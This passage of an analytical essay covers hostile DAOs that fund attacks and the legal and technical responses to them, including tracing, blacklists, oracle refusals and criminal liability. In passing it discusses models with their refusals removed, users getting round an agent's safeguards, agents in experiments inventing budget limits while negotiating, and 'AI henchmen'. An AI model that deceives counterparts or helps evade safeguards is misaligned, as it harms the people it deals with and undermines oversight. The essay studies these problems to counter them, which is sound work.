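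Tracing has an advantage over most detective work because the evidence does not decay. Roman Sterlingov ran Bitcoin Fog, an older mixer that did have an operator. Investigators connected him to it partly through payments he had made in 2011, ten years before his arrest. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that a federal appeals court upheld his conviction in September 2026 and found the forensic evidence reliable enough. A worker who takes a payment from a hostile DAO could likewise be identified years later, perhaps by methods that do not exist yet.

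Ten years is far too long for a government trying to prevent an attack. Tracing mostly identifies people after an attack, so its preventive value depends on whether recruits think about being caught. Many of the teenagers who accept violent work online apparently do not.

Blacklisting works faster because it makes the reward worth less. A $50,000 reward that no exchange will accept keeps its full value only for someone who never needs to exchange it. But a blacklist can also harm people who have done nothing wrong. The day after the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, somebody sent small amounts from the mixer to the public wallets of celebrities, including the television host Jimmy Fallon. Recipients cannot refuse a payment on Ethereum, so they were left holding money from a sanctioned source. The website of Aave, a lending service, blocked some of the wallets that had received it. If everyone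 who received money from a hostile DAO's address were blacklisted, the DAO's members could get anyone blacklisted by sending them a payment.

### When the AI judge declines

If a criminal contract relies on an AI model to judge claims, the model can refuse to answer when it detects a high risk of abuse. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* suggests that oracles should relay these refusals, so that the contract receives no verdict.

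The model needs context to tell what a question is for. Asking whether recent news about the Washington Monument mentions a red balloon is harmless in itself, and a journalist might do so. The survey proposes sending the model the code of the contract that submits the question. If the code contains a reward for vandalism, the model has grounds to refuse a question that would otherwise look innocent. Capable models can usually tell what a short program does, though a contract's author might describe its purpose misleadingly or leave it out of the code.

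Immutability can strengthen this defence, a point the survey does not discuss. A contract with fixed code names its oracle at the start. If the oracle later declines to answer, the contract may have no way to choose another, and the money stays in the contract. One well-publicised case of an attacker going unpaid would also make anyone considering a similar offer less confident of being paid.

The survey warns that somebody could set up a rogue oracle that does not refuse requests. If it were both trustworthy and hard to censor, criminals could use it to avoid the safeguards on all the others. Models with their refusals removed are already freely available, so obtaining one is no obstacle.

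The harder part is earning trust, because a worker about to risk prison would have to believe that an anonymous service would report honestly and still be there after the attack. A new oracle set up for criminals would lack an established one's years of lawful business, and its operator might be a swindler or a police force. Still, a criminal service can build a reputation over time, as some dark-web markets did, so refusal by respectable oracles is more likely to hinder the organisation than to stop it.

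### Screening job advertisements

The organisation also has to advertise, so job sites could screen for its posts. Mehta and Deshkumar's rules for RentAHuman targeted abuse that was fairly common there.

Filtering for attacks would be much harder, because such advertisements must be extremely rare. Suppose that ten posts in a million are part of a planned attack, and that a filter catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless ones. It would catch nine of the ten but also flag about 10,000 harmless posts, so more than 99.9% of its alarms would be false. The same arithmetic applies to an oracle that screens millions of ordinary questions.

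A platform could not reasonably report 10,000 people to the police, but it could ask an employer who wants a parcel moved to say who he is and what is in it. An honest employer can normally answer in a few minutes, while a dishonest one would have to invent an identity, which investigators could then examine. Platforms could also review all the jobs from one account together, to catch surveillance that an employer had split into errands.

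Screening would work best against an employer who needs many unsuspecting workers, because those people are on ordinary job sites. It would do little to stop employers from recruiting people who already know the work is criminal, since employers can find them through messaging apps.

### The case for regulating the code

In *Regulating DAOs* (Schneier on Security, October 2022), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the political scientist Henry Farrell compare a DAO to the golem of Jewish legend, a clay figure that comes to life when someone writes the Hebrew word for "truth" on its forehead. The golem follows its instructions and eventually does terrible things, until a rabbi erases one letter, leaving the word for "death".

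Critics said that the sanctions on Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency mixer, violated free speech. An American judge had ruled in 1996 that computer code is a language and deserves constitutional protection. Schneier and Farrell reply that ordinary language changes the world only by affecting other people, while code makes a machine act. The sanctions prohibited using the mixer but still allowed researchers to publish and teach its source code. If courts put such systems beyond regulation, they argue, anyone planning something illegal would have a strong incentive to turn the operation into a DAO "and then throw away the key".

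Schneier and Farrell do not want to ban DAOs or give governments a general right of access to their workings, and they admit that turning the rules of a business into reliable code is hard. Peter Van Valkenburgh of Coin Center, a group that lobbies for cryptocurrency users, wrote in a rebuttal that Tornado Cash is a tool for privacy and free speech, not a golem.

Schneier and Farrell argue persuasively that a standing offer to pay for arson is not protected speech merely because somebody wrote it in a programming language. Their golem analogy is less helpful about what to do next, because the rabbi could change the instructions on the golem's forehead, whereas nobody can change those of an immutable contract without rewriting the ledger. Regulators can act on the programmers before they launch the contract and on the people and companies that deal with it afterwards. The sanctions worked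 in this second way while they were in force.

Sanctions on a whole mixer also harm people with good reasons for privacy. Because the ledger is public, anyone paid from an ordinary Ethereum address can see that address's other transactions. After the sanctions on Tornado Cash, Vitalik Buterin said that he had used it to donate to Ukraine, to protect the recipients rather than himself. Such sanctions apply equally to a donor like him and to a North Korean hacker. Measures aimed at one contract or one reward do far less damage, because hardly anybody has a lawful reason to deal with a contract that pays for murder. Governments could therefore be much stricter with the hypothetical organisation than they were with Tornado Cash without affecting many innocent people, provided they can identify its contract.

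### Fewer attacks without an off switch

Tornado Cash is an imperfect guide to how far this pressure would reduce attacks. A thief can use a mixer without meeting anyone, and needs nothing more from it once the money comes out. An attack fund has to get people to act, and each of them can be frightened, cheated or caught.

People who believe the threat is realistic can answer that a government that only reduces attacks must keep doing so indefinitely, whereas capturing a commander may end them. Suppose a fund attracts one attempted attack a month, the police foil 80% of attempts, and the fund pays $50,000 for each success. That would mean 2.4 successful attacks a year. With $600,000, the average treasury of a lawful DAO, the fund could pay for twelve successes, so its money would last five years. If the police foiled 95% of attempts, there would be only 0.6 successful attacks a year, but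 the money would last twenty years because the fund pays nothing for failures.

The example assumes that volunteers keep coming at the same rate, no matter how many earlier ones go to prison or find they cannot spend the reward. Tornado Cash lost most of its deposits within weeks, although its users risked much less than an arsonist. A fund that had to pay for months of engineering as the work proceeded would also lose money on failed attempts. The claim that nobody could stop the organisation is therefore most credible when it offers a standing reward for simple attacks that one person can carry out.

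## Who is legally responsible

Under English and American law, people can be guilty of a crime that has no leader. Prosecutors have to prove what each defendant did and what that person knew or intended. A DAO can make both harder to prove, but paying for arson is a crime even if no commander approved the payment.

Suppose a DAO offers $20,000 for burning down an empty warehouse, to pressure the government into cancelling a contract with the warehouse's owner. A stranger sets the fire and collects the reward. The arsonist is plainly guilty. Responsibility is less clear for the author of the smart contract, a donor, a token holder who voted for the reward, a driver who suspected why the arsonist wanted a lift, and a worker who photographed the warehouse for what seemed to be an estate agent.

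### What prosecutors have to prove

The Crown Prosecution Service's *Secondary Liability* explains the rules on conspiracy and on helping with a crime to prosecutors in England and Wales. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* does the same for American lawyers. Separate statutes cover terrorist financing. Under the doctrine of innocent agency, someone who unknowingly carries out another person's crime is not guilty, but the person using them is.

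| Route to a conviction | English law | US federal law |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy | An agreement between at least two people to commit a crime, even if they do nothing more | Knowingly joining such an agreement and intending the crime to happen; the general statute also requires a step towards it |
| Aiding | Intending to help or encourage, and knowing the facts that make the act a crime | Doing something to further the crime, with the purpose that it succeed |
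| Terrorist financing | Knowing, or having reasonable cause to suspect, that money or property may serve terrorism | Intending or knowing that money will pay for an act the statute covers |
| Innocent agency | Using an unknowing person to commit the crime | Wilfully causing someone else to do the criminal act |

The warehouse fire would probably count as terrorism in England. The Terrorism Act 2000, as quoted in *Miranda v Home Sec* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2016), covers action that causes serious damage to property if it is designed to influence a government in order to advance a political cause.

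The American financing offence is narrower. Under the U.S. Code's *Prohibitions against the financing of terrorism*, the money must be for an attack meant to kill or seriously injure people, or for a crime under one of nine listed treaties, such as the one on terrorist bombings. A fire in an empty building might not qualify. But the U.S. Code also punishes anyone who provides resources "knowing or intending" that they will go towards one of a long list of crimes, including setting fire to business property. Under this second offence, prosecutors would not have to prove a political motive.

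### The author of the code

Whoever wrote the contract offering money for this fire is easy to convict, because the offer encourages arson and was meant to. English prosecutors could bring charges before any fire, because the Serious Crime Act 2007 made it an offence to encourage or assist a crime whether or not anyone commits it. The Crown Prosecution Service gives the example of someone who urges a crime in a posted message that the eventual offender never reads. US federal law has a similar offence of soliciting a violent crime.

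English accessories can avoid liability by withdrawing in time, or if their encouragement has "faded to the point of mere background" when the crime happens. An author who regrets the offer cannot withdraw it from an immutable contract, though warning the police might count as withdrawal. If nobody takes up the offer for five years, the author could argue that the encouragement had faded, but the argument would be weak because the reward was still there on the night of the fire. The passage of time does not affect the 2007 Act offence.

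Someone who wrote a general payment program that the DAO later copied is in a much stronger legal position. Just Security compares the American prosecutions of Backpage and FedEx. Staff at Backpage, an advertising site, removed explicit wording from prostitution advertisements and coached customers on rewriting them. Two company officers pleaded guilty and a court convicted three more. FedEx, a delivery company, carried drugs for illegal online pharmacies, allegedly after repeated official warnings, but gave them the same service as its other customers. Prosecutors dropped the FedEx case four days into the trial.

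Backpage was different because it shaped its service around the crime. By that standard, a programmer who publishes an ordinary escrow contract is not an accomplice to every arson it pays for, but one who advises the arsonist on how to claim the reward probably is. As the Tornado Cash prosecutions show, authorities may also charge developers with licensing offences, which do not require them to link a developer to any particular theft.

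### The donor and the voter

A donor who read the offer before sending money is guilty in both England and the United States. A careless donor is at greater risk in England. Sally Lane and John Letts, whom prosecutors accused of sending money overseas that might be used for terrorism, argued that they were guilty only if they had actually suspected this. UKSC Blog's *R v Sally Lane and John Letts* reports that the Supreme Court rejected the argument in 2018. A donor need only have had information that would give a reasonable person cause to suspect it. Someone who gave to a "direct action fund" with the warehouse reward on its front page could therefore be guilty without having thought about how the money might be used. American prosecutors would have to prove that the donor knew what the money would be used for or intended that use.

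Prosecutors would not have to show that the donor's own coins paid the arsonist, because the American terrorist financing offence applies even if nobody uses the money. The offence carries a maximum sentence of twenty years.

Another American offence is supporting a foreign group that the government has designated as terrorist. According to the U.S. Code, the supporter must know about the designation or the group's terrorism, but need not know of a particular plot. A new DAO would not yet be designated, and before designating it, officials would have to decide whether a contract with anonymous users in many countries is a foreign organisation.

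Conspiracy is a difficult charge to bring against a donor who dealt only with a smart contract, because software is not a person and cannot agree to anything. Prosecutors would need evidence that the donor had an agreement with the contract's author or with other donors. The donor would not have a defence merely because the reward depended on someone coming forward. Krook cites a 1985 English case in which men agreed to shoot a friend in the leg if he was convicted of burglary, hoping that he would get a lighter sentence. They were guilty of conspiracy even though the plan was conditional.

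In England, the token holder could not escape liability by arguing that one vote among thousands had no effect. Prosecutors do not have to prove that encouragement had any effect, partly because nobody could show which supporter in a crowd made the difference. A vote for the reward is enough if the voter knew what the reward was for and meant to encourage the fire. An American prosecutor would have to show that the vote furthered the crime and that the voter cast it for that purpose, which should be possible if the vote released the money.

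Merely owning tokens would not make someone guilty, because English courts do not accept guilt by association. It would also be hard to convict someone who approved a vague "campaign budget" without knowing about the warehouse. If the arsonist deliberately chose a victim other than the one the voters intended, prosecutors might have to charge the voters with conspiracy or under the 2007 Act instead of as accessories to that fire.

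### The two workers

The driver who had suspicions is the hardest of the five to judge. Under English law, an accessory must know the essential facts of the crime, but not every detail. In a 1978 case, a member of a terrorist organisation guided a car to an attack without knowing whether it would be a shooting or a bombing. He was guilty because he intended to help with a violent crime of that sort. By the same reasoning, the driver would be guilty if he knew that his passenger meant to destroy something, but not if he only thought the trip was odd.

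People cannot protect themselves by refusing to ask, because American law can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, as Gervais and Nay explain in *The Phantom Agent*. Under the Model Penal Code, an influential template for state laws, a person "knows" a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it is true, unless he actually believes that it is not. If the driver was paid $2,000 for a ten-minute trip and told not to bring a phone, a jury might find that he knew.

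He is unlikely to escape liability by saying that he only wanted the money and did not care about the warehouse. In England, an accessory has to intend to help, but does not have to want the result. The US Supreme Court held in *Rosemond v. United States* (2014) that actively taking part in a crime with full advance knowledge of it is enough to show the required intention.

In English law, the terrorist funding offence covers property as well as money, so the driver could be guilty if he had supplied the van instead of driving it and had reasonable cause to suspect that it might be used for terrorism. If an unexpected guard died in the fire, anyone who knowingly helped with the arson could be guilty of manslaughter, because any reasonable person would see that a fire might hurt someone.

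The photographer who believed the story about the estate agent is innocent. Oxford University Press illustrates the doctrine with a postman who unknowingly delivers a letter bomb. According to *Secondary Parties Crime*, notes from the London barristers' chambers 6KBW, whoever sent the photographer commits the crime as a principal, not as a helper. The rule dates back to at least the sixteenth century. Krook recounts a case from that time in which a man called Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple and she passed it to their child, who died. Saunders was guilty of murder, and his wife was not.

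A worker can lose this protection partway through a job. If the photographer learns about the planned fire and then sells a second set of pictures, he becomes a knowing helper.

The doctrine of innocent agency works well if a person planned the fire and used the photographer, but if an AI agent made the plan by itself, there may be no guilty person behind the photographer.

### When software makes the plan

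Krook examines this problem in five scenarios.

| Scenario | Who could be guilty |
|---|---|
| An ordinary user asks for something lawful, and the agent commits a crime | Workers who knew; probably not the user or developer |
| A criminal user gets round the agent's safeguards | The user, and workers who knew; perhaps a negligent developer |
| Nobody can identify the user | Workers who knew, though the user may be guilty too |
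| Several users give instructions with no chain of command | Each user who intended the crime, and workers who knew |
| Agents instruct other agents, which hire people | Any user who intended the crime, and workers who knew |

He considers four parties in each scenario: the user, the AI, its developer and the hired worker. Of the twenty results, he counts one in which the party is clearly liable, ten in which liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence, and nine in which the party is not liable.

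The figure of nine exaggerates the problem. Five of the nine are the AI itself, which no court can try for a crime. Another is the unidentified user, who is guilty if he ordered the crime, even though the police do not know his name. The law also does not fail if a developer goes free because the guilty user goes to prison.

Everyone escapes liability only if the user wanted nothing illegal, the developer was not at fault, and none of the workers knew they were helping to commit a crime. This could happen in Krook's first and last scenarios. It is more likely with fraud than with a physical attack, because people can set up a company or move money without suspecting a crime, while someone who sets fire to a warehouse knows it is a crime.

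Krook's account of English law needs two corrections. He says that a user who intends one crime is generally responsible for a larger crime of the same kind if he foresaw it as possible, and relies on *Chan Wing-Siu* (1985). The UK Supreme Court (2016) decided that this case had taken "a wrong turning" and that foresight is only evidence of an intention to help, which makes it harder to convict the user when an agent commits a larger crime than he intended. Krook also says that helpers are immune if the planned crime never happens, unless they encouraged it, but the 2007 Act makes many of them liable.

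### Tracing the agent's acts to people

Gervais and Nay answer arguments like Krook's by saying that existing law can usually connect an agent's acts to a human or a company. Courts can do this without deciding whether software has a mind. They already hold employers responsible for what employees do at work, and they enforce contracts that automated systems made without a person checking them. Someone who gives an agent a broad mandate should likewise bear the risk of what it does.

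This is a good answer to who should compensate the warehouse's owner, but a less complete one to who should be punished, since an employer who must pay damages for an employee's mistake is not necessarily a criminal. Gervais and Nay call criminal law the "least tractable domain" for harm by AI. Their main solution is to charge recklessness, which means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Prosecutors would then focus on the decision to release the agent and would not have to show that anyone wanted the fire.

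They support this with two experiments. In fifty trials, agents kept pursuing their goals through a series of obstacles. In a hundred negotiations, agents used tactics that nobody had given them, such as inventing budget limits. An owner who knows about such results cannot easily claim that an agent's dishonesty was a complete surprise. But bluffing about a budget is very different from hiring an arsonist, so the experiments do little to show that an owner could foresee violence.

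Much would depend on whether the person running the agent had warning that it was dangerous. Marjorie Knoller's dogs killed a neighbour in San Francisco after about thirty incidents in which they had been out of control or threatened people or other dogs. Prosecutors charged her with murder even though she had not wanted anyone to die, and the California Supreme Court held that awareness of endangering life could be enough. When a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the distracted backup driver instead. The first person whose money-making agent hires criminals would resemble the car company, but someone who restarted the same agent after it had done so would be much closer to Knoller.

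Krook wants new laws to fill the remaining gaps. He would make it a crime to knowingly bypass an AI's safeguards, and would hold developers strictly liable, without prosecutors having to prove fault, for harm on a scale that threatens society. He also proposes strict liability for users and workers where a risk is common knowledge. For workers, this comes uncomfortably close to convicting a postman who doesn't know what he is delivering. He also suggests requiring workers to make reasonable checks before they accept suspicious jobs, which is fairer and would give them a reason to ask questions they might otherwise avoid.

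He rejects punishing the AI. Banning one copy achieves little if its user can start another, while banning the whole model would affect everyone who uses it lawfully.

### Agents designed to obey the law

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes preventing crimes by AI agents instead of assigning blame afterwards. The law would impose duties directly on AI agents, without giving them any rights, and would require developers to design agents that refuse illegal orders. Earlier proposals usually translated a few rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because AI systems can read ordinary statutes and reason about them.

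They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when it suits their owners. A henchman is like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit to avoid a police search. Making owners liable would therefore prevent some crimes by henchmen, but not those they expected to get away with.

The proposal suits Krook's first scenario very well. The user does not want a crime, so he has no reason to remove the safeguards, and if the agent refuses to commit fraud, the courts do not have to decide who is responsible for it. The proposal does much less about a DAO whose founders can run a modified model on their own computers and want an agent that will break the law. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest technical barriers to keep such agents off large computing facilities, but a plot to burn one warehouse would not need facilities of that size.

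Even a law-abiding agent can be deceived. If a criminal planner asks one agent to provide a map and another to book a van, each may follow the law and still help with the fire, as the photographer did.

O'Keefe and colleagues do not expect agents to obey every minor rule or avoid all legal risk. Their case for requiring agents to follow the law is strongest in government, where immunity often protects officials from lawsuits, and they are unsure where else the requirement would be justified. For sensitive uses, they suggest that anyone who wants to deploy an agent should first have to show that it follows the law.

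### DAOs in court

American courts have let plaintiffs sue DAOs, although the leading cases concern financial regulation and securities law, not violence.

Ooki DAO ran a service for trading cryptocurrency with borrowed money. The founders originally ran the service through a company, then handed control to token holders. One founder said that when regulators asked them to comply, they would be unable to, because they had given it all to the community. In September 2022 the CFTC, the American derivatives regulator, settled with the company and its two founders for $250,000 and sued the DAO.

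The DAO had no address, so the CFTC served the lawsuit through the help box on the DAO's website and a post on the DAO's forum. The judge accepted this and also told the CFTC to serve the founders as token holders. Nobody appeared to defend the DAO. In June 2023 the court ruled that the DAO was a "person" under the Commodity Exchange Act and could be sued as an unincorporated association. The court imposed a penalty of $643,542, banned the DAO from trading and registering, and ordered its website taken offline.

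The case shows that handing control to token holders does not exempt a service from the law. However, it is a weaker precedent than it looks, because the court heard only one side and so had less reason to test the argument. The order was also against the DAO, not each voter personally. The CFTC had defined the DAO's members as token holders who had voted. One of its commissioners, Summer Mersinger, objected that this definition could make people liable for voting on matters unrelated to any offence.

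The Lido ruling was a greater threat to individual members. Lido DAO runs a service that pools customers' ether and earns them rewards for helping to maintain Ethereum. Andrew Samuels, who had lost money on its tokens, sued the DAO and four investment firms, arguing that the tokens were unregistered securities. In November 2024 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss most of the case. He held that, on the facts Samuels alleged, Lido could be a general partnership, which may exist when people run a business together without forming a company. General partners are personally liable for the partnership's debts. The judge held that three of the firms, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly, could be partners because they had allegedly taken a meaningful part in running Lido. He dismissed the claims against the fourth, Robot Ventures.

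This decision was about whether the lawsuit could continue, so it imposed no penalty and did not settle the facts. The decision still alarmed investors, who saw that voting in a DAO might make them liable for its debts. Under a Wyoming law that took effect in July 2024, a DAO with at least 100 members and a nonprofit purpose can become a legal entity whose members are not liable merely for belonging. Uniswap's token holders voted to use this form in 2025.

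Neither precedent exactly fits the hypothetical DAO, which funds the burning of warehouses. A general partnership is a business run for profit, and California defines an unincorporated association as a group with a lawful purpose, so the DAO may be neither. Its victims would probably do better to sue the people who took part than to argue about what kind of body they had formed. Donors and voters can be guilty of a crime whether or not the DAO legally exists.

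### Rules written for banks

Regulators want someone to check transactions before a crime is committed. Volovelsky and Shlomo Agon find that American and European law and the standards of international bodies such as the Financial Action Task Force all rely on a central intermediary, which a DAO may lack.

They propose a global system with seven parts:

- identity checks in tiers;
- automated early warnings;
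- trial schemes in which DAOs operate under supervision;
- responsibility based on the function that somebody performs;
- warnings shared between services;
- reserves or bonds linked to compliance;
- coordinated enforcement across borders.

Responsibility based on function is the most useful of these against a hostile DAO, because it could reach someone who runs the website or manages the treasury but holds no formal office. The bonds and trial schemes require the DAO to cooperate, and one that pays for arson would not. They could still help indirectly, by making lawful DAOs less willing to handle a hostile DAO's money. The proposal also needs agreement between many countries, and a country that refused to join could become a refuge.

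### Companies with no human owner

Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, made the more radical argument in articles from 2014 and 2015 that existing company law might already let software control a legal entity. Someone would form a limited liability company and sign an operating agreement that requires the company to follow a program's outputs. The founder would then leave, and the company would have no human owner or manager. It could still own property, sign contracts and go to court.

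Many American states dissolve a company that has had no members for a certain period. Bayern suggested ways around this, such as having two companies own each other. Gervais and Nay write that AI systems can lawfully operate such companies in several states without continuous human oversight.

Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, saw this as a serious danger in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018). He expected companies controlled by programs to do best in crime and terrorism, because they would not fear punishment. He also doubted that governments would close the loophole. States and countries compete for the fees that companies pay, and most keep poor records of who controls a company.

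The lawyer Matthew Scherer replied that year that Bayern had read the statutes too literally. He argued that legislators had wanted to give human owners more flexibility, and that a court would be unlikely to conclude they had accidentally allowed companies with no humans. Gervais and Nay object to treating the AI as a legal person because it would let the people who built or used it shift the blame to something that cannot suffer punishment.

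Scherer's argument is persuasive about how a judge would treat an openly ownerless company, but less so about whether anyone would notice that a company had no owner. An official who receives a properly completed form has little reason to ask whether a person is making the company's decisions.

Such a company would have limited benefits for the hypothetical organisation. Unsuspecting workers might trust a registered employer, and a bank might open an account for it. But the organisation would then have public filings and a registered agent whom the police could visit, and a court could freeze its assets or dissolve it. The founder who set it up to finance arson would still be guilty.

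The law has one clear but small gap, which concerns companies managed by software. American law imposes a civil penalty of at least $10,000 on a company if a person responsible for managing it commits the terrorist financing offence in that role. If software manages the company, there may be no such person. English law has a similar difficulty, because it often looks to the state of mind of senior managers to decide whether a company is guilty. A legislature could solve both problems by making the company liable for what its software does.

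### Guilty people whom nobody can find

Most of the people who would escape punishment for the warehouse fire would do so because the police could not identify them, reach them or prove what they knew. New criminal offences would not remove these obstacles.

An English court can convict someone of helping with a crime even if the person who committed it is never identified, but prosecutors must prove that somebody committed it. A known donor to an arson attack could therefore be convicted even if nobody identifies the arsonist.

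Prosecuting suspects abroad often depends on diplomacy. The American financing offence applies to acts abroad if, for example, the suspect is American, the target is American property or the suspect later enters the United States. It therefore covers many foreign donors, but the United States cannot force another government to hand them over. The Russian handlers who recruited saboteurs in Europe were mostly out of reach for the same reason, although their conduct was illegal.

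Researchers have suggested giving each agent a unique identifier that connects it to a person or company. Gervais and Nay would also require records of what an agent did, and would let courts draw conclusions against a company that cannot explain its system's behaviour. These rules would help against businesses and ordinary users, but would be much less effective against someone who ran an unregistered agent on his own computer and deleted the records.

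Even a successful trace may not be enough for a conviction. It might show that a wallet sent $500 to the fund and who owned the wallet. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the owner, and not someone else with the key, made the payment, and what he knew at the time. If the DAO's page described the warehouse reward on the day of the payment, an archived copy could be as important as the payment record.
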